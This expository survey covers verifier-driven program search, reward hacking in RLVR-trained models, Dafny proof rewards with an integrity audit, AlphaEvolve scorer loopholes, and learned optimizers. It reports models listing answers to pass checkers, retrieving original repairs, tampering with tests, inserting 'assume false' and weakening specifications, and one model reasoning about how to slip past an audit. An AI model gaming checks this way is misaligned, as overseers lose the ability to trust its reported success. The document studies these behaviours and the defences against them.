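1. A generator proposes a program that passes every test collected so far.
2. A verifier looks for an input on which the program violates the specification.
3. If the verifier finds one, that input joins the tests and the loop repeats. If it proves that there is none, the loop returns the program.

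For example, suppose the goal is a program that sorts three numbers in at most three steps, where each step compares two positions and swaps the numbers if they are out of order. The only test at the start is [2, 1, 3]. The generator proposes "compare positions 1 and 2", which passes. The verifier finds that this program leaves [1, 3, 2] unsorted, so that list becomes a test. The generator adds "compare positions 2 and 3", and the new program passes both tests but turns [3, 2, 1] into [2, 1, 3]. Once [3, 2, 1] is also a test, the generator proposes comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. This program sorts every list of three numbers, so the loop stops.

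The loop had to stop because there are finitely many programs to try. With three pairs of positions to compare and at most three comparisons, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 possible programs. The test that a program fails rules it out permanently, so the loop makes at most 40 proposals. The inputs set a tighter limit. Three different numbers can be in six orders, and each counterexample must be an order not yet among the tests, so there can be at most six counterexamples. If the loop runs out of programs, then none of the 40 works.

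With infinitely many programs and inputs, the loop may run forever. A generator could keep proposing programs that store the right answer to every test so far, and each would fail on the next input. If a correct program exists, always proposing the shortest program that passes the tests prevents this. The correct program passes every test, so no proposal is longer than it, and only finitely many programs exist up to that length.

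This is about as strong a guarantee as a search can have, but it covers only the written specification. With the weak version of sorting, the loop could return the empty-list program on its first attempt, and a preference for short programs makes that more likely. The guarantee also needs a verifier that can rule out every counterexample. Otherwise, the verifier may find no violation only because it missed one. *VERAS* (2026), a system that writes programs for planning problems, therefore distinguishes violations it has found from properties its checks did not cover, and uses this distinction to decide whether to accept a program.

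### When the check is a set of examples

Models trained by RLVR can learn to pass a check on sample cases without finding the general rule. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied this with logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains, including which of them go east. The model has to write a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". An ordinary checker applies the rule to the same trains and checks whether it gives the right directions. Some models just listed the answers (train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on), which passes the check without explaining the difference.

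To detect these answers, the researchers renamed the trains and rechecked each answer, since a rule about red cars would still work but a list of train names would fail. They gave each model 1,000 puzzles at four levels of difficulty. GPT-5 produced 4 shortcuts, GPT-5 nano produced 368, and the models trained without RLVR produced none. (For the closed models, the training method is presumed.) On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano found a real rule for 3% and gave a shortcut for about 74%.

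RLVR training did not always lead to shortcuts. Two versions of the open model OLMo 3 trained by RLVR produced none, although a version with longer RLVR training produced 13. When GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, its shortcuts rose from 0 to more than 80, but its share of real solutions on the hardest puzzles also rose, from 8% to 44%.

Helff and colleagues got better evidence about the cause by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with different checkers and everything else the same. With the ordinary checker, the scores before and after renaming rose together until about step 250. Then the score before renaming kept rising while the score after renaming levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With renaming built into the reward, there was almost no gap. So for this model and these puzzles, the faulty checker caused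 the shortcuts. But an answer that listed a full description of every eastbound train's cars would pass even the better checker without finding the rule.

### Do stronger models outgrow every verifier?

Tests for real software miss more errors than tests for puzzles do. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how Alibaba trains its Qwen models to repair code. The training tasks come from past changes to public projects. The model gets the code from before a repair, with a description of the problem, and earns the reward if its own repair passes the tests.

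Before using a set of tests, the team confirms that the broken code fails it and the original repair passes. This shows that the tests distinguish those two versions, but not that they accept every correct repair or reject every wrong one. Some tests required spelling mistakes from the original code.

A model can also pass by finding the original repair. The team removed later changes from each project's history and disabled network access for tasks that didn't need it. The model still retrieved a copy of the repair in 4.3% of attempts, and 72.3% of those attempts passed, compared with 60.0% overall. Attempts that tampered with the testing software passed 41.5% of the time, so by then tampering was not associated with success.

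The team then added a monitor that reads the log of each attempt and penalizes suspicious actions, such as opening the page with the original repair. It kept adding new patterns to the monitor as the model found new shortcuts. These are the averages on three benchmarks of software repair:

| Attempts | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests without triggering the monitor | 40.2% | 60.5% |
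| Pass the tests and trigger the monitor | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor scores almost 8 points higher than the model trained with it on tests alone, but 20 points lower when only passes that did not trigger the monitor count. However, the second comparison relies on the same monitor used in training, so shortcuts the monitor misses are counted as legitimate passes.

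*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve. Every practical verifier is a proxy for what people want. A stronger model can find differences between the two that a weaker model could not, and training rewards it for exploiting them. The verifier therefore has to improve along with the model.

This argument is convincing for tests and for goals that nobody has fully written down, but it does not carry over to an exact formal objective. If a verifier accepts only programs that meet $U$, even a more capable model can't find an accepted program that violates $U$. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. But a verifier can require a proof that a program meets $U$ and reject any program that comes without one. It will then reject some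 correct programs, which Rice's theorem makes unavoidable, but it will never accept a wrong one. The argument still applies to the specification and the software around the verifier, because people write both and can make mistakes that only a strong model will find.

### How Dafny proves a program correct

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. A programmer writes preconditions, which callers must satisfy, and postconditions, which the program guarantees in return. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give the example of a program that searches an array for a value $x$ and returns a position $i$. It has three postconditions:

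- $i$ lies between 0 and the length of the array.
- If $i$ is less than the length, the element at position $i$ is $x$.
- No element before position $i$ is $x$.

A result equal to the length means that $x$ is absent. A program could always return 0 if the specification didn't require the element at position $i$ to be $x$, and it could always return the length, reporting $x$ as absent every time, if there were no requirement about earlier elements.

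The obvious program looks at each element in turn. Dafny cannot run this loop on every possible array, so it needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds before every pass. Here the main invariant is that no element before position $i$ is $x$. Dafny checks that this is true at the start, that each pass keeps it true, and that it implies the postconditions when the loop ends. It also checks that the loop ends and never reads outside the array. Each check is a proof obligation, which Dafny sends to an automatic solver. If the invariant is missing or too weak, Dafny rejects even a correct program.

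In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models without special training could vericode, which means writing a program and its proof from a formal specification. The models usually had five attempts per task and saw the error messages from earlier attempts. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. The mix of problems differs between the languages, so these figures don't measure the languages' difficulty alone. Adding a description in English made no significant difference.

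### Training against the proof instead of the tests

Ma and colleagues went further and used the verifier as a reward. The model writes the program and the invariants or other annotations that the proof needs, but it cannot change the specification. It has up to 20 turns to run the verifier, read the errors, try the program on inputs and submit answers, and its best submission counts.

A reward of 1 for a verified program and 0 for anything else gives no training signal when every attempt at a task fails, as also happens with theorem provers. It also lets a model earn the full reward for a worthless program by weakening a postcondition or inserting "assume false", which makes the solver accept a contradiction, from which it can prove every remaining obligation.

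To reward partial progress, the system counts the proof obligations of each kind before the model starts. If there are $N_c$ obligations of kind $c$ and the verifier reports $e_c$ failures, the model gets credit for the share $r_c=\max(0,N_c-e_c)/N_c$. The obligation ratio is a weighted average of these shares:

$$\Omega=\frac{\sum_c w_c r_c}{\sum_c w_c}.$$

When the model has to write the code, postconditions have a weight of 1, preconditions and safety checks (such as staying inside an array) have 0.5, and loop invariants and termination have 0.25. The ratio leaves out any kind that a task does not involve. For a task with four postconditions and two safety checks, a program that fails only one postcondition has a ratio of $(1\times0.75+0.5\times1)/1.5$, or 0.83. Because the counts are fixed in advance, the model cannot raise its score by adding and proving the invariant "true".

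An integrity audit deals with cheating. It compares the specification in the submitted program with the original, clause by clause, and it looks for commands that make the verifier accept something without proof. The score is

$$s=\Omega-A-3F+2V .$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the submission changed the specification, $F$ is 1 if it assumed something it should have proved, and $V$ is 1 if the program verifies and passes the audit. All three are otherwise 0. The numbers put the possible outcomes in a fixed order:

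| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Verified program, original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest but incomplete proof | 0 to 1 |
| Changed specification, even if it verifies | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumed part of the proof | −2 or lower |

Not submitting gets a low score because most early attempts earn close to 0, so the model would otherwise lose almost nothing by giving up. The share of attempts without a submission rose during the first 20 steps of training.

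A second model also helps. The researchers trained it only to write annotations and then froze it. It rewrites the annotations in every submission, and the better of the two versions counts. The main experiment used a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and tested it on 124 held-out Dafny programs:

| Training | Held-out programs verified |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1% |
| Imitation of reference solutions | 53.2% |
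| Pass-or-fail reward, with helper | 71.0% |
| Partial credit and audit, no helper | 88.7% |
| Partial credit and audit, with helper | 93.5% |

The two runs that scored 71.0% and 93.5% differ only in the reward, and the gap between them is 28 programs. The helper accounts for six programs. For every method, the researchers report the checkpoint that did best on the held-out programs, which slightly inflates all the trained results. Claude Opus 4.7 verified 97.6% under the same rules without this training.

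Ma and colleagues attribute the gain to groups of attempts that all fail, where only partial credit gives a signal. That is probably not the whole explanation. In a related task, where the model only adds annotations to a correct program, the untrained model was about equally successful (67.4%), but the pass-or-fail reward did almost as well as the new one (75.2% against 76.7%).

The skill partly carried over to a new language. The success rate on Verus programs, which were absent from training, rose from 17.2% to 36.6%. The learning method also mattered. When training used the same reward but added a second network to predict scores, the training reward rose while the share of held-out programs that were verified fell. The second network learned to predict the large penalties, which are easy to spot, instead of progress on the proof.

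### How often did the audit catch something?

At the start of training, between 10% and 45% of submissions on the Dafny benchmark failed the audit, depending on model size. The failure rate fell in every run and ended near zero for the 35-billion-parameter model. On SWE-Proof, a benchmark of specifications for real Python projects, the rate ended at 0.4% when the model wrote the code.

Many of these failures were probably not attempts to cheat. In one published episode, the model had to add annotations but also rewrote a "for" loop as a "while" loop, which the audit rejects. Two turns later it submitted an essentially empty program. Dafny reported success because there was nothing left to prove, but the audit changed the score to −0.6. The empty submission looks like an accident, because the model had just planned a sensible invariant. On the next turn it submitted that invariant with the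 original code and earned the full score of 3.

In another episode, which is harder to excuse, the specification required a whole number $z$ with $x<z^2<y$ whenever $y-x$ is more than 2. This is impossible for $x=4$ and $y=8$, since no square lies strictly between them. The model worked this out, wrote a comment saying so, and inserted "assume false". Dafny accepted the program, which would have earned 3 points without the audit. With the audit it earned −3, partly because the submission had also dropped a line of the specification. The model had disclosed the problem in its comment, but in its next turn it reasoned about what the audit would accept, considering whether an "assume" with different wording would be allowed.

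The audit's comparison of specifications is stronger than its search for forbidden commands. The comparison catches any change because the right version is known, but the search depends on a complete list of forbidden commands, like the list of nine exploits in LongCat-Flash-Prover's training.

A verified program can also fall short because it only models the real software. In one experiment on SWE-Proof, the system had to write a verified Python program with the behaviour a bug report asked for, and also repair the project itself. In the last evaluation, 87.2% of the verified programs were accepted, but only 72.5% of the repairs passed the project's hidden tests. So in at least 16 of the 109 tasks, the verified program was accepted but the repair failed.

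### Finding out whether a specification is too weak

The audit protects the specification from the model, but it doesn't help if the specification was already weak. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of specifications that language models had translated from one language into another, and found a handful that a trivial program could satisfy, because either the translation had lost a condition or the human author had never included it. The models were judged on whether their programs verified, so a trivial program would have counted as a success.

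The defences included a language model that compared each translation with its source to catch replacements such as a postcondition that is just "true". Some Lean tasks also had tests, which the models did not see until they had finished. Tests are a poor substitute for a proof, but they are useful alongside one because they don't depend on the wording of the formal specification. For example, a sorting program that always returns an empty list would fail a test on any non-empty list.

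A verifier can also check the specification itself, for example by trying to prove that any two outputs allowed for the same input are equal. The weak version of sorting fails this test because it allows both the empty list and [1, 2, 3] as outputs for [3, 1, 2]. The full version passes. Lin and colleagues applied the same idea to Lean when they looked for problems with two provable answers. This test does not suit specifications that allow several outputs on purpose, such as "find any shortest route", and it can't detect a specification whose only allowed output is wrong.

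The problem gets worse when the model writes the specification itself. Ma and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which models given this task sometimes wrote weakened versions of the specification, so they froze their own.

### Searching for a higher score

Many problems in mathematics have no pass mark. They ask for the best object someone can find, so the natural check is a score. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for such objects in four steps:

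1. It picks some of the better programs found so far.
2. A language model writes changed versions of them.
3. An evaluator, which the user supplies, runs the new programs and scores them.
4. The best ones join the collection, and the loop repeats.

In most of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, the programs were themselves search methods. Each had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far, and was scored on the best object it found. One slow call to the language model could then start a fast search through millions of candidates.

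Unlike a policy trained by reinforcement learning, AlphaEvolve needs its evaluator throughout its search, because it can't choose between two programs without the score. The search as a whole therefore optimizes for the score by construction. It remains uncertain whether the score is $U$ and how close the search will get to the maximum.

It got close on most of the 67 problems they tried. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others. One success concerned Kakeya sets. Take a three-dimensional grid of $p^3$ points, where $p$ is a prime and coordinates wrap around. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the aim is to make it small. The researchers scored each program on many primes at once, to favour patterns that work in general. AlphaEvolve found sets with at most

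$$\tfrac14p^3+\tfrac78p^2-\tfrac18$$

points for every prime that is one more than a multiple of 4. For $p=5$, that is 53 of the 125 points. The earlier bound had the same two leading terms but was less precise about the rest.

A good average score on many primes does not prove anything about the other primes. Here, another Google system, Deep Think, wrote a proof of the formula, and AlphaProof translated it into Lean. The proof in four dimensions was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

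How far the search gets depends on what the researchers tell the system as well as on the score. In a related two-dimensional problem, AlphaEvolve at first found sets much weaker than those mathematicians already had. The researchers then told it that sets of a certain size were possible, without saying how to build them. With the same evaluator, it eventually matched that size up to a small error term.

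### Loopholes in the scorer

Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the setup instead of solving the problem. One cause was that the evaluator tested a condition only at separate points when it should hold everywhere.

Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function $(x-0.3)(x-0.4)$ passes at all eleven points, but at 0.35 it equals −0.0025. Multiplying the function by a million makes that value −2,500, and it still passes. With a finer grid, other functions could still be negative between the points. Limiting the function's slope makes it possible to fix this. If the slope is never steeper than 1, the function can't fall by more than 0.05 between a grid point and the middle of the gap. An evaluator that requires a value of at least 0.05 at every grid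 point then guarantees the condition everywhere, though it rejects some valid functions. The researchers repaired the triangle problem in the same way, with bounds that hold for every graph.

Another approach guides the search with a rough score and certifies the result in exact arithmetic. *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026) does this for formulas that approximate derivatives on a grid while preserving certain identities exactly. A language model might return coefficients that almost satisfy the identities, so here it proposes only the structure of the formula. Ordinary software solves for the coefficients, a separate verifier tests them, and the final step converts selected results to exact fractions and certifies them.

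Sometimes the scorer can make illegal answers impossible. For packing equal circles into a square, Bérczi suggests that the program should propose only the centres $(x_i,y_i)$, and that the scorer should compute the largest radius that fits:

$$r=\min\Bigl(\min_i\{x_i,\,1-x_i,\,y_i,\,1-y_i\},\ \tfrac12\min_{i<j}\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert\Bigr).$$

Here $c_i$ is the centre of circle $i$. The program does not output a radius, so it cannot output one that makes circles overlap. A centre outside the square makes $r$ negative, so spreading the points a million units apart no longer raises the score.

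The search can be quite simple if the scorer is sound. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) used one language model call per round, kept no collection of earlier programs, and relied on an independent verifier. For $28, it broke ten records in a public table of packings. *AgentDiscover* (2026) cites a comparison of 30 search strategies with equal budgets, none of which reliably beat a simple baseline. It hands the whole search to a coding agent. This creates a new problem, since the agent can run code and must be kept from altering the evaluator.

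### When most of the work is designing the scorer

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) gives the clearest account of this work. It concerns an unsolved problem in geometry. Mathematicians try to remove singularities, which are points where a shape is not smooth, by repeating an operation called a blow-up. To show that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, which gives each stage a value that keeps going down. The values come from a set in which nothing can go down forever, such as the whole numbers from 0 upwards. AlphaEvolve searched for such a function, and the score counted violations on a list of test singularities.

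In the first few runs, the search exploited a loophole: the function's input included the number of new pieces the blow-ups had created so far. This count rises at every step, so a function that returns its negative goes down at every step of any process, including one that never ends. Bérczi closed the loophole by giving the function only a fixed list of measurements of the current stage and testing that equal inputs always produced equal outputs.

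A later run found a function with no violations on 71 singularities, but its values were continuous. Continuous values can decrease forever, as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on do, so even a perfect score would not have shown that the process ends. The next version took discrete values and also had no violations.

Bérczi then found a counterexample to a conjecture based on that function. He added it and other difficult cases to the tests, bringing the total to 100, and AlphaEvolve found a new function that passed them all. This is counterexample-guided synthesis with a mathematician as the verifier, but without the guarantee that the result is correct in every case. There are infinitely many singularities, and no one can yet check them all, so the function supports a conjecture but does not prove it. The project took about eleven runs, and refining the tests, measurements and scoring rules took more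 time than anything else.

Bérczi had a different problem in his combinatorics experiments. The answer to a graph problem should not depend on how the points are numbered, but a program can score well by relying on the numbering in the test cases. He therefore scrambled the numbering in each case several times and used the lowest score, so a program that worked for only one numbering gained nothing. The renamed trains served the same purpose. In both cases, the designers knew of a change that should not affect a correct answer and built it into the check.

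## Do learned optimizers minimize the function they are given?

Many of the programs that AlphaEvolve evolved were themselves search methods. A learned optimizer is a neural network trained as a search method. Its objective is to make a function $f$ as small as possible, and it uses information about $f$ to propose steps that reduce it. Usually $f$ is the training loss of another neural network, and its variables $\theta$ are that network's weights.

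Ordinary gradient descent moves $\theta$ against the gradient by a fixed multiple $\eta$, called the step size. A learned optimizer replaces this rule with a network $g$:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-g\bigl(\nabla f(\theta_t),\,s_t;\,\phi\bigr).$$

Here $s_t$ is a memory of the run so far, such as running averages of past gradients, and $\phi$ contains the weights of $g$. To find $\phi$, researchers run the optimizer for $T$ steps on many functions and adjust $\phi$ to reduce

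$$\mathcal L(\phi)=\mathbb E_f\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}f(\theta_t)\right].$$

This process is called meta-training. Its objective is an average over tasks for a fixed number of steps, and it does not include a new function $f$ given to the optimizer later. After meta-training, $\phi$ stays fixed, and the update rule does not check whether a step has reduced the new $f$.

### A step size that works on one function and diverges on another

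Suppose $g$ multiplies the gradient by a step size $\eta$, and meta-training uses only $f(x)=x^2/2$. The gradient is $x$, so each step takes $x$ to $x-\eta x$. The best value is $\eta=1$, which reaches the minimum in one step from any starting point.

The gradient of $f(x)=3x^2/2$ is $3x$, so the same rule takes $x$ to $x-3x=-2x$. Starting from 1, $x$ goes to −2, then 4, then −8. After ten steps, $f$ has risen from 1.5 to about 1.6 million. The optimizer uses the correct gradient and moves in the right direction every time, but its steps are too long for a function that curves three times as sharply. In general, each update with step size $\eta$ multiplies $x$ by $1-\eta c$ on the function $cx^2/2$, so $x$ converges to the minimum only if $\eta$ is less than $2/c$.

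Including the steeper function in meta-training may not be enough. Suppose it makes up 1% of the tasks, and every run starts at $x=1$ and lasts one step. The average final loss is

$$0.99\,\frac{(1-\eta)^2}{2}+0.01\,\frac{3(1-3\eta)^2}{2},$$

which is lowest at $\eta\approx0.86$. This step size still diverges on the steeper function, where it multiplies $x$ by about −1.57 each time, but the run ends before that does much damage to the average. If the runs last ten steps, the divergence dominates the average and the best step size falls to about 0.52, which converges on both functions. So the mix of tasks and the length of the runs both affect which functions the optimizer can handle.

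### The first learned optimizers and VeLO

*Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues, 2016) trained a small recurrent network as an optimizer. On new functions from the family it was trained on, the network beat standard methods with tuned step sizes, including Adam, a hand-designed optimizer that scales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients.

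They also trained an optimizer on 100-step training runs of a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The optimizer still beat the standard methods up to step 200, and it still worked when the network had twice as many hidden units or a second hidden layer. But it failed when they replaced the network's smooth activation function with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

Six years later, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) used about 4,000 TPU-months of computing (a TPU is Google's chip for machine learning) to train an optimizer called VeLO on a wide range of tasks. They tested it on 83 tasks similar to those in meta-training. On all of them, VeLO reduced the loss faster than Adam with a tuned step size, and on about half it was more than four times as fast. On more than 85% of the tasks, a single run of VeLO beat the best of 1,000 differently tuned runs of a stronger version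 of Adam.

VeLO's meta-training used only the loss at the end of each run. Andrychowicz and colleagues had added up the loss at every step because the final loss alone gave their training method too little information. That sum is a proxy if the user wants a low final loss. Metz and colleagues found that training on the final loss led to lower final losses. It also led to some runs in which the loss stops falling or even rises for a while, then drops sharply just before the end.

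To time this drop, VeLO must be given the number of steps in the run, which *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) lists as a caveat. Metz and colleagues compared four ways of extending a run past that number on 620 tasks. Simply continuing was the worst in 52% of cases, and in the examples they inspected, the loss tended to drift slowly upwards. Restarting VeLO from scratch on the partly trained network often made the loss jump, because VeLO's meta-training runs had all started from random weights.

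This is informative about pursuit. The function and its gradients are the same just before and just after the planned end of the run, but VeLO's steps become worse. So its steps depend on $f$, since the gradient is an input, but also on a clock that was a reliable guide only within the runs it trained on. These are failures of skill, and they give no reason to think that VeLO is minimizing some other function. (Whether networks that plan internally can acquire goals of their own is a separate question.)

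VeLO also did worse on tasks that were far from its training data:

- **Larger networks.** It fell behind tuned methods above roughly 500 million weights. On a language model with 8 billion, it was unstable and did worse than an untuned hand-designed optimizer, although it used four times as much data per step.
- **Longer runs.** Meta-training included runs of up to 200,000 steps. On one task that predicts the energy of crystals, VeLO was far better than the tuned alternative up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 steps or more it was worse than the alternative, and also worse than its own shorter runs.
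- **Reinforcement learning.** When VeLO trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, the robot did walk with one learning method, though less well than with Adam. With another method it only learned to stand still.

### Celo and ELO

More recent work has tried to get wider coverage from much less computing. *Celo* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) trained an optimizer in 24 GPU-hours on four tasks, each classifying 8 by 8 pixel images with a tiny network. It then tested the optimizer on 17 unfamiliar tasks, including small language models, with runs of 2,000 steps. Each optimizer's score was the final loss of the best tuned Adam run divided by its own, averaged over the middle half of the results. Celo scored 1.20 and also beat 14 other hand-designed optimizers. VeLO's design, trained with the same small amount of computing, scored only 0.96. The original VeLO scored 1.41, but its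 meta-training had covered tasks like these.

Celo succeeds partly because its training creates new tasks from old ones. In each training run, the program picks a random number $\tau$ between 0.001 and 1,000, divides the small network's starting weights by $\tau$, and multiplies the weights by $\tau$ whenever it uses them. The network's initial outputs stay the same, but its gradients change. In the step-size example, substituting $x=\tau z$ turns $x^2/2$ into $\tau^2z^2/2$. With $\tau=\sqrt3$, this is the steeper function on which the original step size diverged. Without this rescaling, Celo's score fell from 1.20 to 1.07.

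Celo was unstable on the larger tasks of AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training methods. A hybrid that kept Celo's schedule of step sizes but used Adam's update rule could handle these tasks, though it finished behind the tuned alternatives. Moudgil and colleagues concluded that Celo's learned update rule was the weak part. The follow-up, *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026), instead identifies the learned schedule as the weak part.

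The learned optimizer Celo2 rescales every step to a standard length, so the network mainly supplies a direction, and it lets the user choose the step size. Meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours, on runs of up to 2,000 steps. Celo2 then remained stable for 50,000 steps on an image classifier, and it trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights to a lower loss than AdamW, the version of Adam most common in large-scale training. On a language model with 124 million weights, it roughly matched Muon, a newer hand-designed optimizer for weight matrices. The best version of Celo2 finished with a loss of 3.3559 and Muon with 3.3564.

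These results depend on meta-training and on a step size chosen by measuring performance on the new task. For most tasks, the experimenters tried seven step sizes on each and reported the best run, as they did for AdamW. In the step-size example, a user who tried 1 and 0.3 on the steeper function would see at once that 1 diverges.

Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, try to fix the weakness on long runs. They point out that most meta-training starts every run from random weights, so it uses much of its compute on early steps that the optimizer already handles well. Their method, ELO, saves the point in a run where the loss was lowest, just before it levelled off or diverged, and starts 80% of later runs from such a point. This alone made meta-training unstable, so the network first learns to imitate the steps of a hand-designed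 optimizer, whose influence gradually fades to zero.

Meta-training with ELO took less than 7 GPU-hours and used the same four tiny tasks as Celo. Huang and colleagues applied it to Celo2 and to a simpler learned optimizer, and used the results to train two standard image classifiers for 50,000 steps:

| Optimizer | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.81% | 74.03% |
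| Simple learned optimizer | 65.31% | 32.10% |
| Simple learned optimizer with ELO | 74.08% | 75.15% |
| Celo2 | 75.76% | 75.86% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.11% | 76.42% |

Celo2 with ELO reached a lower loss than both AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights. However, the experimenters had used the 124-million model to choose the 80% figure, so that result is not a fully independent test. Muon did better at 1.3 billion weights. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their optimizers transfer to other model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones do.

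The learned optimizers also needed stronger data augmentation (more random changes to the training images) than AdamW. With the amount that suited AdamW, they tended to overfit. Overfitting is not a failure to minimize $f$, because an optimizer can reduce $f$, the loss on the training images, very effectively and still lower the accuracy in the table, which is measured on new images.

Some designs restrict what the network can do much more tightly. Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026), in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, let their network choose only how much weight to give averages of past gradients. They trained it on runs of 160 steps, and it still worked after 100,000 steps on a small language model. The evidence that it beats Adam is weaker, because they ran Adam with its default settings. On another small language model, its final loss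 was only 0.4% lower than Adam's, and applying it to all of that model's weights made each step take 2.3 times as long.

### Transformers that take gradient steps

A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, can learn to do something similar without anyone designing it as an optimizer. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, studied small transformers whose input is a list of examples $(x_i,y_i)$ followed by a new $x$, for which the network must predict $y$. Suppose a linear model $y=w\cdot x$ starts with $w=0$ and takes one gradient step on the squared error, $\tfrac12\sum_i(w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2$. Its prediction is then

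$$\eta\sum_i y_i\,(x_i\cdot x).$$

A simplified attention layer can compute a step of gradient descent exactly. It multiplies the new $x$ by each $x_i$ and uses the products to weight the $y_i$. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained one-layer networks of this type closely matched such a step.

The step size $\eta$ is part of the trained weights, so the earlier problem returns. Suppose the true rule is $y=2x$, $\eta=1$, and the network sees one example. If the example is (1, 2), the prediction for $x=1$ is 2, which is correct. If the example is (2, 4), the prediction for $x=1$ is $4\times2=8$, although the correct answer is still 2. The squared error is also built into the weights, so a user could not tell the network to minimize the absolute error instead. The close match was found in small, simplified networks on artificial regression data, and large language models may work differently.

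### Networks that plan routes

Combinatorial problems involve finding the best of a finite but enormous number of options, such as the shortest tour that visits every city on a map once and returns to the start. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, trained networks to find such tours by reinforcement learning. The network chooses one city at a time, and the program blocks cities already visited, so every tour is legal. The reward is the negative of the tour's length, so maximizing the reward is exactly the same as minimizing the length.

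The tours were good but not optimal. They were on average 0.34% longer than the best possible tour for 20 cities and 4.53% longer for 100, with a separate network for each size. Sampling 1,280 tours from the network for 100 cities and keeping the shortest reduced its excess to 2.26%. (Checking outputs in this way is a more general strategy, which does not depend on how the network works.)

*Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Joshi, Cappart and colleagues, 2021) found that networks trained on small maps failed to generalize to much larger maps of practical interest. The layout of the cities also matters, because cities are usually scattered evenly on training maps but form clusters in reality.

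Some specialization is unavoidable. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite a theorem that no search method does better than random choice when averaged over all possible combinatorial problems. A method can therefore beat random choice on some problems only by doing worse on others, and the training distribution determines which problems it does better on.

### Guarantees from a safeguard

A simple way to prevent divergence is to check each learned step and take a classical one if the check fails. Vítků, Prémont-Schwarz and Feyereisl (2022), in *A Simple Guard for Learned Optimizers*, compute both steps and keep whichever gives the lower loss.

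In the step-size example, suppose the learned rule uses $\eta=1$, the classical rule uses $\eta=0.1$, and both start at $x=1$. On $x^2/2$, the learned step goes to 0 and the classical step to 0.9, so the guard takes the learned step and reaches the minimum in one step. On $3x^2/2$, the learned step goes to −2, where the loss is 6, and the classical step goes to 0.7, where the loss is 0.735, so the guard takes the classical step every time. After ten steps, $x$ is about 0.03, whereas the learned rule alone would have reached 1,024.

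Vítků and colleagues prove that the guarded method converges to the minimum if $f$ is smooth and strongly convex (curving upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount) and the classical step size is small enough. For the loss of a neural network, which is not convex, they expect convergence only to a local minimum, a point that is better than its surroundings but perhaps not the best overall.

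An earlier method by Heaton, Chen and colleagues (2020), *Safeguarded Learned Convex Optimization*, uses a different test. Let $T(x)$ be the point that a classical algorithm would move to from $x$. At a minimum the algorithm stays where it is, so the distance between $x$ and $T(x)$ is zero. The safeguard accepts a learned proposal $y$ if

$$\lVert y-T(y)\rVert\le\alpha\,\mu_k ,$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant below 1 and $\mu_k$ is a reference value based on earlier steps. If $y$ fails the test, the method moves to $T(x)$ instead. The theorem states that the distance to the set of solutions goes to zero. It assumes that the problem is convex and has a solution, that the classical algorithm belongs to a standard convergent class, and that $\lVert x-T(x)\rVert$ grows without limit far from the origin.

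The convergence guarantee comes from the safeguard. If it accepts infinitely many learned steps, $\mu_k$ shrinks to zero, which forces the accepted points towards a solution. If it accepts only finitely many, then after the last of them the method is just the classical algorithm, which converges by itself. Neither case of the proof uses any fact about the learned network or its training, so a network with random weights would have the same guarantee, though it would probably be slower.

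These checks require extra computation. Heaton and colleagues' test needs an extra gradient at the proposed point, which the program can compute only after the network proposes it. The loss guard can compute its two candidates in parallel, but must then evaluate the loss at both. A strict check can also reject useful steps, because learned optimizers often do well overall while temporarily raising the loss. Heaton and colleagues therefore let $\mu_k$ lag behind the most recent progress. In one of their tests, on data unlike the training data, the safeguard activated only at steps 2, 7 and 12.

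Vítků and colleagues let each method take ten steps before comparing them. Their learned optimizer, trained on runs of 100 steps, began to diverge after about 1,000 steps even on its own training task, while the guarded version switched to gradient descent and continued to improve. To save time, they estimated the loss from ten small batches of data, a shortcut the theorem does not cover. On one unfamiliar dataset, the guarded version also began to diverge after 20,000 steps. The researchers suspect that the loss was so low by then that errors in estimating it were larger than the difference between the candidates.

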